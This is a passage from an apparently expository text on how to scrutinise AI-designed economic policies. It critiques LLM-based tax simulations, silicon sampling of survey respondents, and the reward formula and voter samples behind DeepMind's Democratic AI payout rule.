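Trott and colleagues carried out a version of the second step. They varied the effect of restrictions on infections by up to 15% and on unemployment by up to 50%. The AI policies still beat the real ones in most cases, though not when both effects changed a lot. But the researchers did not retrain the AI policies for each case, so their test shows how well a finished policy performs when the simulation has errors, not whether different assumptions would have produced a different policy.

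Using the same seeds for both versions of a simulation can make the comparison more precise. If *A* and *B* are the results of the two versions, then

variance of (*A* − *B*) = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

When luck affects both versions alike, the covariance is positive and much of the luck cancels out, but if a change in behaviour sends the two economies down different paths, the covariance can fall to zero and the shared seeds no longer help. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examines this in TaxAI, a simulated household economy in which the government taxes income, wealth and consumption.

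The reviewer also needs a standard for what counts as a large change. The minimum is the distance between repeated runs of the same setting, a median of 0.15 in the AI Economist, because a smaller difference could easily be chance. For a more demanding standard, the reviewer can keep the agents fixed, switch the planner's objective and measure how far the rates move. If a plausible change in η moves them just as far, whoever set η had as much influence on the tax as whoever chose the objective.

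## Check a language model used as citizen or planner

A reviewer of the AI Economist can look up η and work out roughly how strongly its agents respond to tax. This is harder in a newer kind of simulation, where language models (the programs behind chatbots) play the taxpayers, the planner or both. Researchers describe each taxpayer in ordinary words and ask the model what that person would do. The answer depends on the description and on whatever preferences the model acquired in training.

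### How the LLM Economist sets a tax

In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues at Princeton had one small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, play both the planner and 100 workers. They drew each worker's earning power from a curve fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each worker also had an age, a gender, an occupation and a short biography, or persona, that a language model wrote from population statistics.

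One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes are "a punishment for success". Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The workers' incomes are based on census data, but their opinions about tax are not, because the survey doesn't collect them. Karten and colleagues also sampled traits such as age and occupation separately, so the personas only approximate how these traits combine in real people.

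In one version of the simulation, workers weigh income against effort with a formula much like the AI Economist's. In another, the language model also rates each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied with the tax. A dissatisfied worker incurs a fixed penalty, large enough that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves the worker's utility.

In a published example, the model labels an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 as satisfied because the tax leaves at least 65 cents of the next dollar earned and takes less than 25% of total income. Neither limit appears in the entrepreneur's biography.

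The planner has to maximise utility weighted by inverse pre-tax income, as in the AI Economist. Because the utilities include the penalty, the biographies can change the tax. Suppose a higher rate on incomes near $180,000 would add 4 points to the planner's score if nobody were dissatisfied with it, and each dissatisfied entrepreneur subtracts 1 point. Raising the rate gains the planner a point if three entrepreneurs are dissatisfied but loses a point if five are, so in the second case it leaves the rate alone. Rewriting two biographies would therefore change the policy, even if everyone's skills and income stayed the same.

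Dividing by current income can also raise the score when a worker becomes worse off. A worker with an income of 100 and a utility of 40 adds 0.4 to the score. If a tax leads that worker to earn only 50, and utility falls to 30, the worker adds 0.6. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the published runs, so the planner does not seem to have raised its score this way.

The planner starts from a flat tax or the US schedule. At the beginning of each tax year, it receives a text with the spread of incomes and utilities, recent scores and the best schedule so far. It can then raise or lower the rate in each of seven brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The workers adjust their hours over 128 steps, prompted by messages such as "Decreasing labor decreased utility", and the simulation shares out the revenue equally and calculates the new score. The model's weights don't change, so it learns only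 from the text.

A standard run of 3,000 steps allows only about 23 tax schedules to be tried, whereas the Salesforce team compared billions of designs. The starting schedule, the model's built-in assumptions about reasonable taxes, and the wording of the instructions therefore matter more. When Karten and colleagues deleted the sentence telling the planner to settle on schedules that had worked, the planner's score fell from 85% to 63% of the best attainable.

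With satisfaction penalties, the planner's final schedule scored 93% higher than the US one. The planner had flattened the four lowest brackets and cut the top rate by 5 points. Part of the gain probably came from satisfying workers, since the penalty had almost disappeared by the last year for the one worker whose utility the team plotted. That part measures how well the tax suited opinions that a language model had written. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner, which achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, ahead of the Saez schedule.

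### Political labels written by the researcher

In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) rebuilt the AI Economist with language-model agents. Six characters, three of them skilled builders, trade materials, houses and building skill. Another agent, the game master, sets their taxes. Dizaji instructed it to maximise either productivity or equality.

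Dizaji compared three systems of government. Under the "Full-Libertarian" system, each character chooses whether their taxes fund wood, stone or iron production. Under the "Full-Utilitarian" system, the game master chooses for everyone, and under a mixed system, the game master counts the characters' votes. These definitions are unusual. The game master sets the taxes in all three systems, which many libertarians would reject, and a utilitarian would judge a system by the welfare it produced, whoever made the decisions.

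The characters seemed to build more houses under the "Full-Utilitarian" system when the game master was told to pursue equality, and more under the "Full-Libertarian" system when it was told to pursue productivity. Dizaji calls the work exploratory and says the findings need further evaluation. Even if they are confirmed, they concern who decides how to spend taxes in this game and are weak evidence about libertarian or utilitarian politics.

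Later simulations contain similar choices. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), language-model households live under a policy the researchers fixed in advance: a basic income for everyone, no tax on the poorest households and twice the base rate on the richest. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates elections and parliaments in an economy with taxes and transfers. It assumes that legislators elected by a district give that district's interests a weight of 0.7 and their party's position a weight of 0.3.

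Onami and colleagues also tested whether simulated voters abandon candidates who cannot win, as political scientists expect. But for some voting systems, the prompt mentioned wasted votes and named the likely winners, so a model could reproduce the expected pattern just by following the prompt. The team acknowledges that its comparison measures responses to this guidance as well as to the polls.

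### Preferences that came with the model

| Where values enter | Example | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Maximise equality" | The researcher |
| Persona data | An entrepreneur who resents tax | The researcher, survey respondents or a language model |
| Training | A habit of splitting money equally | Nobody designing the tax |

Reviewers can read a prompt or a biography and ask for changes, but they can infer a model's trained preferences only from its behaviour. The company that trained the model has some influence over those preferences. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites a study of 24 conversational systems in which models fine-tuned on human feedback leaned left, while models without that training gave no consistent answers.

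Many experiments on these preferences use the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, most of which usually split the money equally. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen kept more than the others. Gemini gave away much more when the prompt said "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

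Models differ more in other games. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer, however unequal. The four models in *Outraged AI* (2025) punished unfair splits more often than people did, and their punishment rose sharply when a split moved from 15:15 to 16:14. A simulated public built on Gemma might accept a tax that one built on those four models would reject.

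A planner has to divide things between other people, and standards of fairness may conflict. In an example adapted from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), Anna values a lamp at 45, a clock at 20 and a radio at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Anna gets | Ben gets | Value to Anna, Ben | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Lamp | 35, 35 | Equality (nobody gets the clock) |
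| Lamp | Clock and radio | 45, 65 | The worse-off person |
| Lamp and radio | Clock | 80, 40 | The total |

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models a set of problems like this one that people had answered in an earlier study. People often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it also met another standard, such as leaving nobody envious. When the researchers gave the models a list of divisions to choose from, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one. A model used as a tax planner might therefore favour different people depending on whether it has to write a tax schedule or choose one from a list.

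In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models. Each allocator's score was fairness (one minus the Gini index of tasks received) multiplied by efficiency (successes relative to cost), which closely resembles equality times productivity.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
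| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the recipients with the highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a utilitarian preference for efficiency over equality, but their baselines cast doubt on this. No model reached even 60% of the efficiency of the simple rule in the last row, and random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Some of the inequality probably reflects poor allocation rather than a preference. The team found that several leading chat models relied too heavily on the recipients' initial ratings.

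The models look more egalitarian when they judge economic policies. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) varied the predicted effects of five policies and found that models responded more to unemployment and inequality than to growth, inflation or government debt.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions about 15%, compared with 40% to 45% in real European budgets, and gave housing about four times its real share. The models differed widely. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. An even split among the twelve areas would give each 8.3%, so GPT-4o's figure may reflect the list of areas more than any view about pensioners. The prompt for Spain also mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment.

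A model's choices can also depend on the language of the prompt. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports that models reached agreement in 93% of bargaining games in English but only 84% in Gujarati. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) found that switching from English changed models' trade-offs between money and inconvenience more than any other change to the prompt. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also found large differences between languages, but warns that some of its translations differed in wording, so language may not explain all of the differences.

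*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people by giving them the same questions, in the same order, as 150 human participants, each of whom had judged whether their share of a pirate treasure was acceptable. The models agreed with the matching person 55% to 67% of the time, while random answers would match half the time. Larger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra reached 61%, while the much smaller Phi-4 reached 67%. Unlike some of the people, the models almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off, although other models were generous in the dictator game.

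### Simulated respondents and real ones

Researchers also use language models to answer surveys in place of people, a practice called silicon sampling. Such samples can get averages roughly right, but they usually understate how much people's answers differ. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found both patterns when they had GPT-5.4 imitate 2,012 respondents to the World Values Survey in Singapore.

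Simulated workers can match real ones on average and still lead to a bad tax. Suppose the highest tax rates that real workers will tolerate are spread evenly from 10% to 50%, while the simulated workers' limits are spread evenly from 25% to 35%. Both average 30%. At a rate of 24%, none of the simulated workers object, but 35% of the real ones do.

The simulated people may also hold combinations of opinions that real people do not. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this on 100 questions from each of two US surveys. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between real respondents and their nearest real neighbours. A result of 1 means the simulated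 sample covers the population as well as another human sample would.

| Method | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Drawing each answer separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also links answers to each other | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Drawing answers separately beat all six language models in the main test, even though it ignores every connection between a person's opinions. The language models were at some disadvantage, because the two statistical methods had access to the real answers. Stronger language models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap in some cases, but no setting matched the statistical model in the last row.

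Errors also differ between groups. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that the opinions in models' answers cluster around those of younger, liberal people in rich Western countries, and that simulated members of minorities tend to be caricatures. Lam and colleagues cite another study of Singapore in which accuracy was highest for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much lower for Malays aged 35 to 44. If a tax were tested on such a sample, the results would be least reliable for people who already have fewer votes.

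Language models can be less accurate at simulating people's economic behaviour than their opinions. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepalese town and gave 20 of them a cash grant. After about 13 simulated days, the recipients had spent 3% to 4% of it, compared with 20% to 50% for human households. Estimates for people usually cover a longer period, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a planner that relied on these agents would conclude that cash transfers barely help local shops.

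### The case for the method

Lam and colleagues estimate that simulating 60,360 respondents with language-model agents costs about $300, or half a cent each, using the faster of their two methods. Researchers can also give agents different jobs, families and beliefs without writing an equation for each. Karten and colleagues note that their agents state reasons in plain language, which reviewers can read, whereas the AI Economist's agents only act. These reasons need careful reading, because Han and colleagues found that the standard of fairness in models' written reasoning depended mainly on the wording of the question.

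The method also captures some real patterns. Human well-being varies most among people with low incomes. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six models understated the overall variation but still showed less variation at higher incomes.

Proponents answer the criticisms mainly by adding human data. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites improvements from training models on survey answers and from building agents from interviews with real people, and proposes richer personas for cases with no individual records. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) discusses correcting simulated answers with a small human pilot survey.

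Basing agents on interviews works well when the aim is to predict individuals. Han and colleagues cite such agents that were about 85% accurate on follow-up tasks. But Kumagae and Kaneko point out that these agents can predict each answer well and still misrepresent which opinions tend to occur together in a population. Training on human answers also has limits. When Han and colleagues trained two models on human fairness judgments, the models learned mainly to give the most common answer, which would further reduce the spread of opinion.

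Karten and colleagues present their system as a way to test ideas before any real use. This is reasonable, since a simulation can expose an obvious flaw in a tax even if its citizens are unrealistic. Recommending a particular rate requires much better evidence about the people who would pay it.

### Checks to ask for

The designers should replace the workers' model and the planner's model separately, then report the tax rates and each group's gains and losses. Karten and colleagues report that Llama reached 90.0% of the maximum welfare score, GPT-3.5 97.8% and GPT-4o 98.2%. These scores measure how well each model pursued the objective, but not whether the three would have taxed the same people. Regmi and colleagues found that changing the model in the simulated town shifted every outcome they measured, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect.

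A reviewer should check whether rewording the prompt changes the results. Einwiller and colleagues used ten neutral wordings and ran each ten times, which is a reasonable minimum. For a tax planner, the reviewer should also ask for runs in other languages and from different starting tax schedules, and for a run that swaps the personas' opinions about tax but keeps every income the same. If the swap changes the tax rates, those opinions influenced some of the policy.

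The designers should ask real people in similar circumstances the same questions they asked the simulated workers, in the same words. They should report the average, the spread and the combinations of answers, with separate results for minorities, and show that the model beats a simple statistical baseline. Nobody has yet lived under a newly designed tax, so the best available test is a past reform. The designers can take a model whose training data end before the reform, give it the old rules and the new ones, and compare its predictions with what people did.

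## Trace how votes are turned into a reward

The tax planners in the previous sections mostly optimized a welfare formula that researchers had written. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind team wanted to replace that formula with players' votes. But its planner needed millions of practice games, far more than people could play, so a formula generated the votes during training. Anyone who wants to know whose aims the finished rule serves therefore has to examine that formula as closely as a tax planner's reward.

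### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds together. In each round every player receives an endowment of coins, keeps some and contributes the rest to a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a payout rule divides it among the four. A player with endowment *e* who contributes *c* and receives a payout of *y* ends the round with *e* − *c* + *y* coins.

One player, the head player, gets 10 coins per round. The other three, the tail players, all get the same endowment, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

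The team used three payout rules as baselines, each named after a view of justice. Here, *C* is the total contributed, and *P* is the sum of the four players' contributed fractions *c*/*e*.

| Rule | Payout to a player | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × *C*/4 | Equal shares for all |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × *c* | You get back what you put in, with growth |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × *C* × (*c*/*e*)/*P* | Shares follow the fraction of your endowment you gave |

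Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 and everybody contributes everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. The libertarian rule pays the head player 16 and each tail player 3.2. Both egalitarian rules pay everyone 6.4.

The two egalitarian rules differ once a player withholds coins. Under strict egalitarian sharing, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so a selfish player contributes nothing and still shares in what the others contribute. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a tail player who contributes nothing gets nothing from the fund and ends the round with 2 coins instead of 6.4.

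The head player has less reason to contribute, because contributing everything leaves them with 6.4 coins and keeping everything leaves them with 10. More generally, if all four players contribute everything and the tail players have *t* coins each, the liberal egalitarian rule pays the head player 0.4 × (10 + 3*t*), which is more than 10 only if *t* is above 5. The head player therefore loses from full cooperation when the tail players have 2 or 4 coins each, and gains when they have 6 or more.

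In Experiment 1, with 756 people, contributions fell over time under strict egalitarian sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins soon learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the tail players were poorer. A popular rule therefore has to give the tail players a good share without discouraging the head player, who supplies most of the money, from contributing.

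### From recorded games to a trained planner

To build simulated agents, the team trained neural networks on 4,809 ten-round games from its pilot studies. The networks learned to predict how many coins a player would contribute next, given what all four players had contributed and received so far. The games covered various payout rules, including early versions of the AI's rule. About a quarter used endowments of 10, 5, 4 and 3, while only 322 used 10, 2, 2 and 2.

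The networks learned to contribute like people, but they did not learn to vote. For that, the researchers wrote a voting model by hand:

probability of voting for rule A over rule B = 1/(1 + exp(−1.4 × (*R*_A − *R*_B)))

Here *R* is the player's total payout from the fund over ten rounds, divided by the player's endowment. The slope, 1.4, sets how sharply votes respond to a difference in *R*. When both rules give the same *R*, the probability is 50%.

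The planner was another neural network. In each round it received the four players' endowments, their contributions and the fraction of the endowment each had contributed, and it output four shares of the fund that added up to 1. In every training step, the simulated agents played 512 games under the planner's rule and 512 under a rival rule, and the voting model produced 2,048 predicted votes. The algorithm then adjusted the planner to raise the sum of those votes. Training ran for 10,000 steps, so the planner was trained on about five million games.

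The rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which the team had picked through a simulated tournament among a family of payout rules with two settings. One setting determined whether payouts followed the number of coins contributed or the fraction of the endowment contributed, and the other determined how much payouts depended on a player's own contribution rather than on other people's. The liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others, though some only narrowly. Koster and colleagues report in their preprint that it took 53.3% of the simulated votes against the libertarian rule and 50.6% against a half-and-half mixture of the two. The team therefore used the same voting model to choose the planner's opponent and to train the planner.

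### The rule the planner learned

The result resembles the liberal egalitarian rule with a threshold. It pays people roughly according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half.

Suppose the head player contributes 2 coins out of 10 and each tail player contributes 2 out of 2. The fund grows to 12.8 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule pays the head player 0.8 and the tail players 4 each. The AI rule would pay the head player next to nothing, which leaves nearly 4.3 for each tail player.

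Koster and colleagues say this combines ideas from across the political spectrum, since it makes up for a poor start in life and also penalises free riders. They call it progressive because it favours players who began with less at the expense of the player who began with more.

### What the voting model rewards

The planner's reward was a sum of predicted votes, but we can still work out a welfare weight for each player, just as for a tax planner. If *p* is the probability that a player votes for the planner's rule, one more coin for that player adds about

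1.4 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*

to the expected number of votes. For a head player who is undecided (*p* = 0.5), this is 0.035. For an undecided tail player with an endowment of 2, it is 0.175, five times as much. An extra coin over the whole game raises the head player's probability of voting for the rule from 50% to about 53%, and the tail player's to about 67%. With tail endowments of 4, 6 and 8, the ratio falls to 2.5, 1.7 and 1.25, and it disappears when everyone has 10.

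These weights closely resemble the AI Economist's inverse-income weights, but they come from a prediction about voters rather than a welfare function.

Ordinary welfare functions have no equivalent of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for undecided voters and close to zero for anyone whose vote is nearly certain. A tail player with 2 coins who is 95% likely to support the rule has a weight of 0.033, slightly less than an undecided head player. A planner that counts votes therefore gains most by paying people who might still change their minds, much as a political party focuses on swing voters.

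The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep. Suppose a head player keeps all 10 coins in every round under rule A, but contributes all 10 under rule B for a payout of 6.4 each round. This player earns 100 coins under A and 64 under B. But *R* is 0 under A and 6.4 under B, so the voting model predicts that the player will almost certainly vote for B. A simulated head player could therefore vote for the rule that leaves it poorer, and that vote would count toward the planner's reward.

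### How real players voted

New groups of four played ten rounds under the AI rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted for the rule they wanted to play again for money. The rivals were the three baselines in Experiment 2, an AI rule trained on a different kind of simulated agent in Experiment 3, and human referees in Experiment 4.

| Rival | Share of votes for the AI rule |
|---|---|
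| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% (513 of 776) |
| Libertarian | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% (951 of 1,744) |
| Rule trained on rational players | 57.2% (421 of 736) |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The result against the liberal egalitarian rule matters most, because that was the strongest baseline and the one the planner had trained against. Koster and colleagues report that the AI rule won only 47.4% of the votes under the greatest inequality, which they treat as a tie. That figure combines groups whose tail players had 2 coins with groups whose tail players had 4. The preprint lists them separately, next to the shares that the simulated voters gave:

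| Tail players' endowment | Simulated votes for the AI rule | Real votes for the AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulated voters gave the AI rule a narrow win everywhere. Real voters were much less uniform, and with tail endowments of 2 they preferred the liberal egalitarian rule by 210 votes to 162. Four votes from one group are not independent, so this is weaker evidence of a defeat than 372 independent votes would be. The planner also had little room to improve on the liberal egalitarian rule there, since a tail player with 2 coins can contribute only 0, 1 or 2.

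The detailed counts add up to 1,768 votes, not 1,744, which would lower the AI rule's overall share from 54.5% to 53.8%. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came mostly from groups with equal endowments, where there was no inequality to correct. Without those groups, the AI rule won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9%.

With equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are the same rule, because equal fractions mean equal numbers of coins. The AI rule was tested against it under each name and won 64.5% and 59.9% of the votes. Tacchetti and colleagues say that in this setting the planner overpaid generous contributors, presumably so that people would discover sooner that contributing was worthwhile. The AI rule's popularity therefore came partly from teaching people the game quickly, which has little to do with redistribution.

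The University of Exeter, where one of the researchers works, announced in *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions* that players liked the AI system better than any human-designed one. This is true of the overall totals, but not of the most unequal groups.

Experiment 4 tested whether people could do the planner's job. The researchers recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour on simulated agents and paid them £2 for every vote they won. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, new players preferred the AI rule to the referees' decisions. The referees were less willing to give the head player a low payout, and they did too little to reward tail players who contributed a large share of their small endowments.

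To make the comparison fairer, the researchers delayed the AI's decisions so that players wouldn't favour it merely for being faster. But the referees trained mainly on three practice games, while the planner trained on five million. Koster and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing, and that the referees could remember what each player had done earlier, which the planner could not. Still, the referees were learning to win votes from the same voting model, and experience of real people may not help much with that.

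### Imitators or self-interested agents

In Experiment 3, the researchers tested whether the planner needed human data at all. They trained a second planner the same way, but replaced the imitators with rational players that tried to earn as much as possible. Each rational player began with a random level of generosity. After every round, it worked out whether contributing a little more or less would have raised its return, assuming the others' contributions stayed the same, and adjusted accordingly.

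The second planner learned to pay the tail players and neglect the head player. This failed with real people because the head player soon stopped contributing and everyone, including the tail players, earned less.

The experiment by Koster and colleagues shows the value of recorded contributions, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that human data may be crucial for designing mechanisms. With equal endowments, the AI rule trained on imitators did about as well as the other rule, with 47.9% of the votes. It won clearly when the tail players had 6 or 8 coins, with 66.7% and 64.5%, but got only 55.4% and 51.4% when they had 2 or 4. Both planners used the same voting model, so the experiment does not test whether that model was right.

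Self-interested agents can be good enough for training a planner with a different objective. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a planner on such agents in a similar game, but rewarded it for the players' total earnings instead of votes. They then tested it on 236 groups of people with endowments in the proportions 10, 5, 4 and 3. The planner produced higher earnings than equal, random or either kind of proportional sharing. One possible reason is that a planner rewarded for total earnings has no incentive to neglect the head player, whose coins count as much as anyone's. The data were somewhat patchy because the team discarded 39% of the responses after participants dropped out.

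### How far the designers built in the progressive result

Oliver Hauser, a co-author at Exeter, said in the university's announcement that "the AI only discovered these policies by learning to maximise human votes". The planner actually maximised the output of a formula that gave a coin for a poor player up to five times the weight of a coin for the rich one. That weighting may have built in the progressive rule that the planner is said to have discovered.

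The DeepMind team answers that it based the formula on payout divided by endowment because that ratio had predicted people's votes better than anything else in the pilot studies, not for political reasons. The planner also learned similar rules when the researchers varied the slope over a wide range. Whatever the formula contained, real people made the final judgment, and they mostly preferred the result.

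Later votes, from Experiments 2 and 3, partly support the pilot finding. Payout divided by endowment helped predict votes in the comparisons with all four rivals. But the plain number of coins also helped predict votes in the comparisons with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, and in both the statistical evidence was stronger for coins than for the ratio. A formula that used both measures would have fitted these votes better and given the head player's coins more weight.

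Raising the slope makes every player's vote more sensitive to money, but a tail player with 2 coins remains five times as sensitive as the head player. Varying the slope therefore doesn't test the effect of dividing by endowment. To test that, the team would have had to train a planner without the division.

Dividing by a player's endowment cannot change which rule that player prefers, because the endowment stays fixed during the game. It means only that one coin sways a poor player's vote more than a rich player's. This may well be true, since a coin is half of one player's endowment and a tenth of the other's. But a planner trained on the formula gives more to players whose votes are easier to sway, which is a value judgment even if the prediction is correct.

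The votes of real people are the team's best argument, because they show that most of those who lived under the rule found it acceptable, at least compared with the alternatives offered. But nobody could vote on a rule trained with a different formula, so the votes can't show that this rule was the most popular one possible.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) came closest to such a test in *HCMD-zero*. They had a program learn from recorded votes how people choose, and they used no hand-picked rival in training. They still ended up with a similar rule, which won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian one. This suggests that the hand-written formula was not the main source of the progressive result.

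A likelier source is the make-up of the groups. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 and everybody contributing fully, the liberal egalitarian rule gives each tail player 3.2 coins a round more than the libertarian rule does, and the head player 9.6 fewer. If people vote for their own payout, the liberal egalitarian rule wins by three votes to one, whether or not anyone divides by endowment. The planner could not take everything from the head player, who would stop contributing, but within that limit it was trained to win votes from three poorer players and one richer one. Koster and colleagues defend this set-up as realistic, because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in real economies. It was still the researchers' choice, and a game with three rich players and one poor one might have produced a very different rule.

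### Choices outside the voting model

The team assigned the endowments at random, so no head player had earned the extra coins. Other experiments suggest that random assignment makes people more willing to redistribute. In *Equality, Equity and Incentives* (2010), Balafoutas, Kocher and colleagues gave the members of three-person groups 5, 10 and 15 tokens and let them vote on how much of a common fund to share equally and how much in proportion to contributions. Chance decided the endowments in some groups, and a quiz decided them in others. People voted mainly in their own interest, with the poorest favouring equal shares and the richest proportional ones, but both voted for more equality when chance decided the endowments. The published version, *Equality, equity and incentives* (2013), adds that earned endowments also led to less cooperation.

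The harsh side of the AI rule may also have won votes because chance decided who was rich. In *Luck or merit?* (Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues, 2025), groups of two rich and two poor players voted on whether to fine people for the money they kept back. The poor voted for fines more often when luck had made them poor than when they had done worse on a task. When they knew only that luck and merit were equally likely to be the cause, they behaved much as they did when merit had decided. Only 41 groups took part in the voting, so the result needs repeating. But a rule that withholds money from a rich free rider would probably be less popular if that player had earned the advantage, and most real incomes depend on a mixture of luck and effort.

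How the game was presented may also have helped egalitarian rules. Everyone began with ten rounds of equal sharing. In later rounds, the screen first showed an equal split as the "original" earnings and then the result after the referee had stepped in. With full contributions from 10, 2, 2 and 2, the libertarian rule would have appeared to take 3.2 coins from each tail player and give 9.6 to the head player, although it only returned each player's own contribution plus growth. A screen that started from the libertarian payouts would have shown the egalitarian rules taking 9.6 coins from the head player. Koster and colleagues say they checked for such an effect by adding ten libertarian rounds, though these still came after the equal ones. They report that people still preferred the AI rule in every condition they tried.

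The planner's options were also limited. It had to return the whole fund in every round, so it could not save money for a later round, and any money it withheld to punish free riders went to other players. It could not take the coins that players kept, which protected the head player much as the option to leave a market protects an advertiser.

The planner was rewarded for the total number of votes it received, not the number of elections it won. Winning one group by four votes to none and losing another by the same score therefore earned it the same reward as two ties. If it had been rewarded only for winning, a fourth vote would not have increased its reward once it had three.

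The researchers also gave the planner no memory of earlier rounds. This kept its rule simple enough to draw on a chart and prevented the planner from keeping a record on any player, so the rule treated a player's first selfish round exactly like the tenth.

In a later project, several of the same researchers gave the planner a memory and changed its target from votes to money. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which the planner hands out resources from a shared pool and players decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can run out. The planner's reward was the total amount players kept over the whole game.

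The new planner learned to exclude selfish players for a few rounds and then draw them back with a generous offer. In the first experiment, players earned about 150% more than under a rule that shared resources in proportion to past returns, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that copied the planner's main pattern of sharing more equally when the pool was full. The simple rule divides about a tenth of the pool equally when it is 90% full and about half when it is 97% full, and it divides the rest according to what people last returned.

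A retrained planner later earned players more in total than the simple rule did, but distributed the money less equally. When asked, players clearly preferred to play under the simple rule again, and they found it fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained to them how the simple rule worked but had told them only the goal of the AI rule, which may account for some of the difference.

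## Ask who voted and who tested the result

The voting model in Democratic AI determined how strongly a coin would sway each simulated player's vote, and other choices determined which players were simulated. Anyone who trains a mechanism on votes has to decide who belongs to the electorate, how many of its members are rich or poor, how to count the votes, and which options to put on the ballot.

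| Choice | Democratic AI | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Online workers in the UK and the USA | A random sample of the public, or the people the rule will affect |
| Rich and poor | One head player and three tail players in every group | Equal numbers, or a rich majority |
| Counting | One vote each, added up | Points for rankings, or a guarantee for minorities |
| Options | Two rules per vote | Three or more, including rules that voters propose |

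Koster and colleagues recruited their players over about eight months from two crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do short jobs for pay. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. The team recorded no personal information, which protected the players' privacy but means nobody can check whether the voters resembled the public in age, income or politics, or reweight their votes to correct for any difference.

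The players who tested the finished rule were new, as far as the team could tell, but they came from the same platforms as the players whose behaviour had trained it. The test therefore shows that the rule's popularity carried over to other online workers in the same two countries. The team excluded games with missing data, so the test left out anyone who gave up. Players did not know whether a person or a program was dividing the fund, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known.

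### The same two rules with a different electorate

Changing who is in the group can reverse the vote even if nobody changes their mind about what is fair. Suppose everyone contributes their whole endowment and votes for whichever rule pays them more. The liberal egalitarian rule then pays each player 1.6 times the group's average endowment, while the libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own endowment.

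| Endowments | Liberal egalitarian payouts | Libertarian payouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
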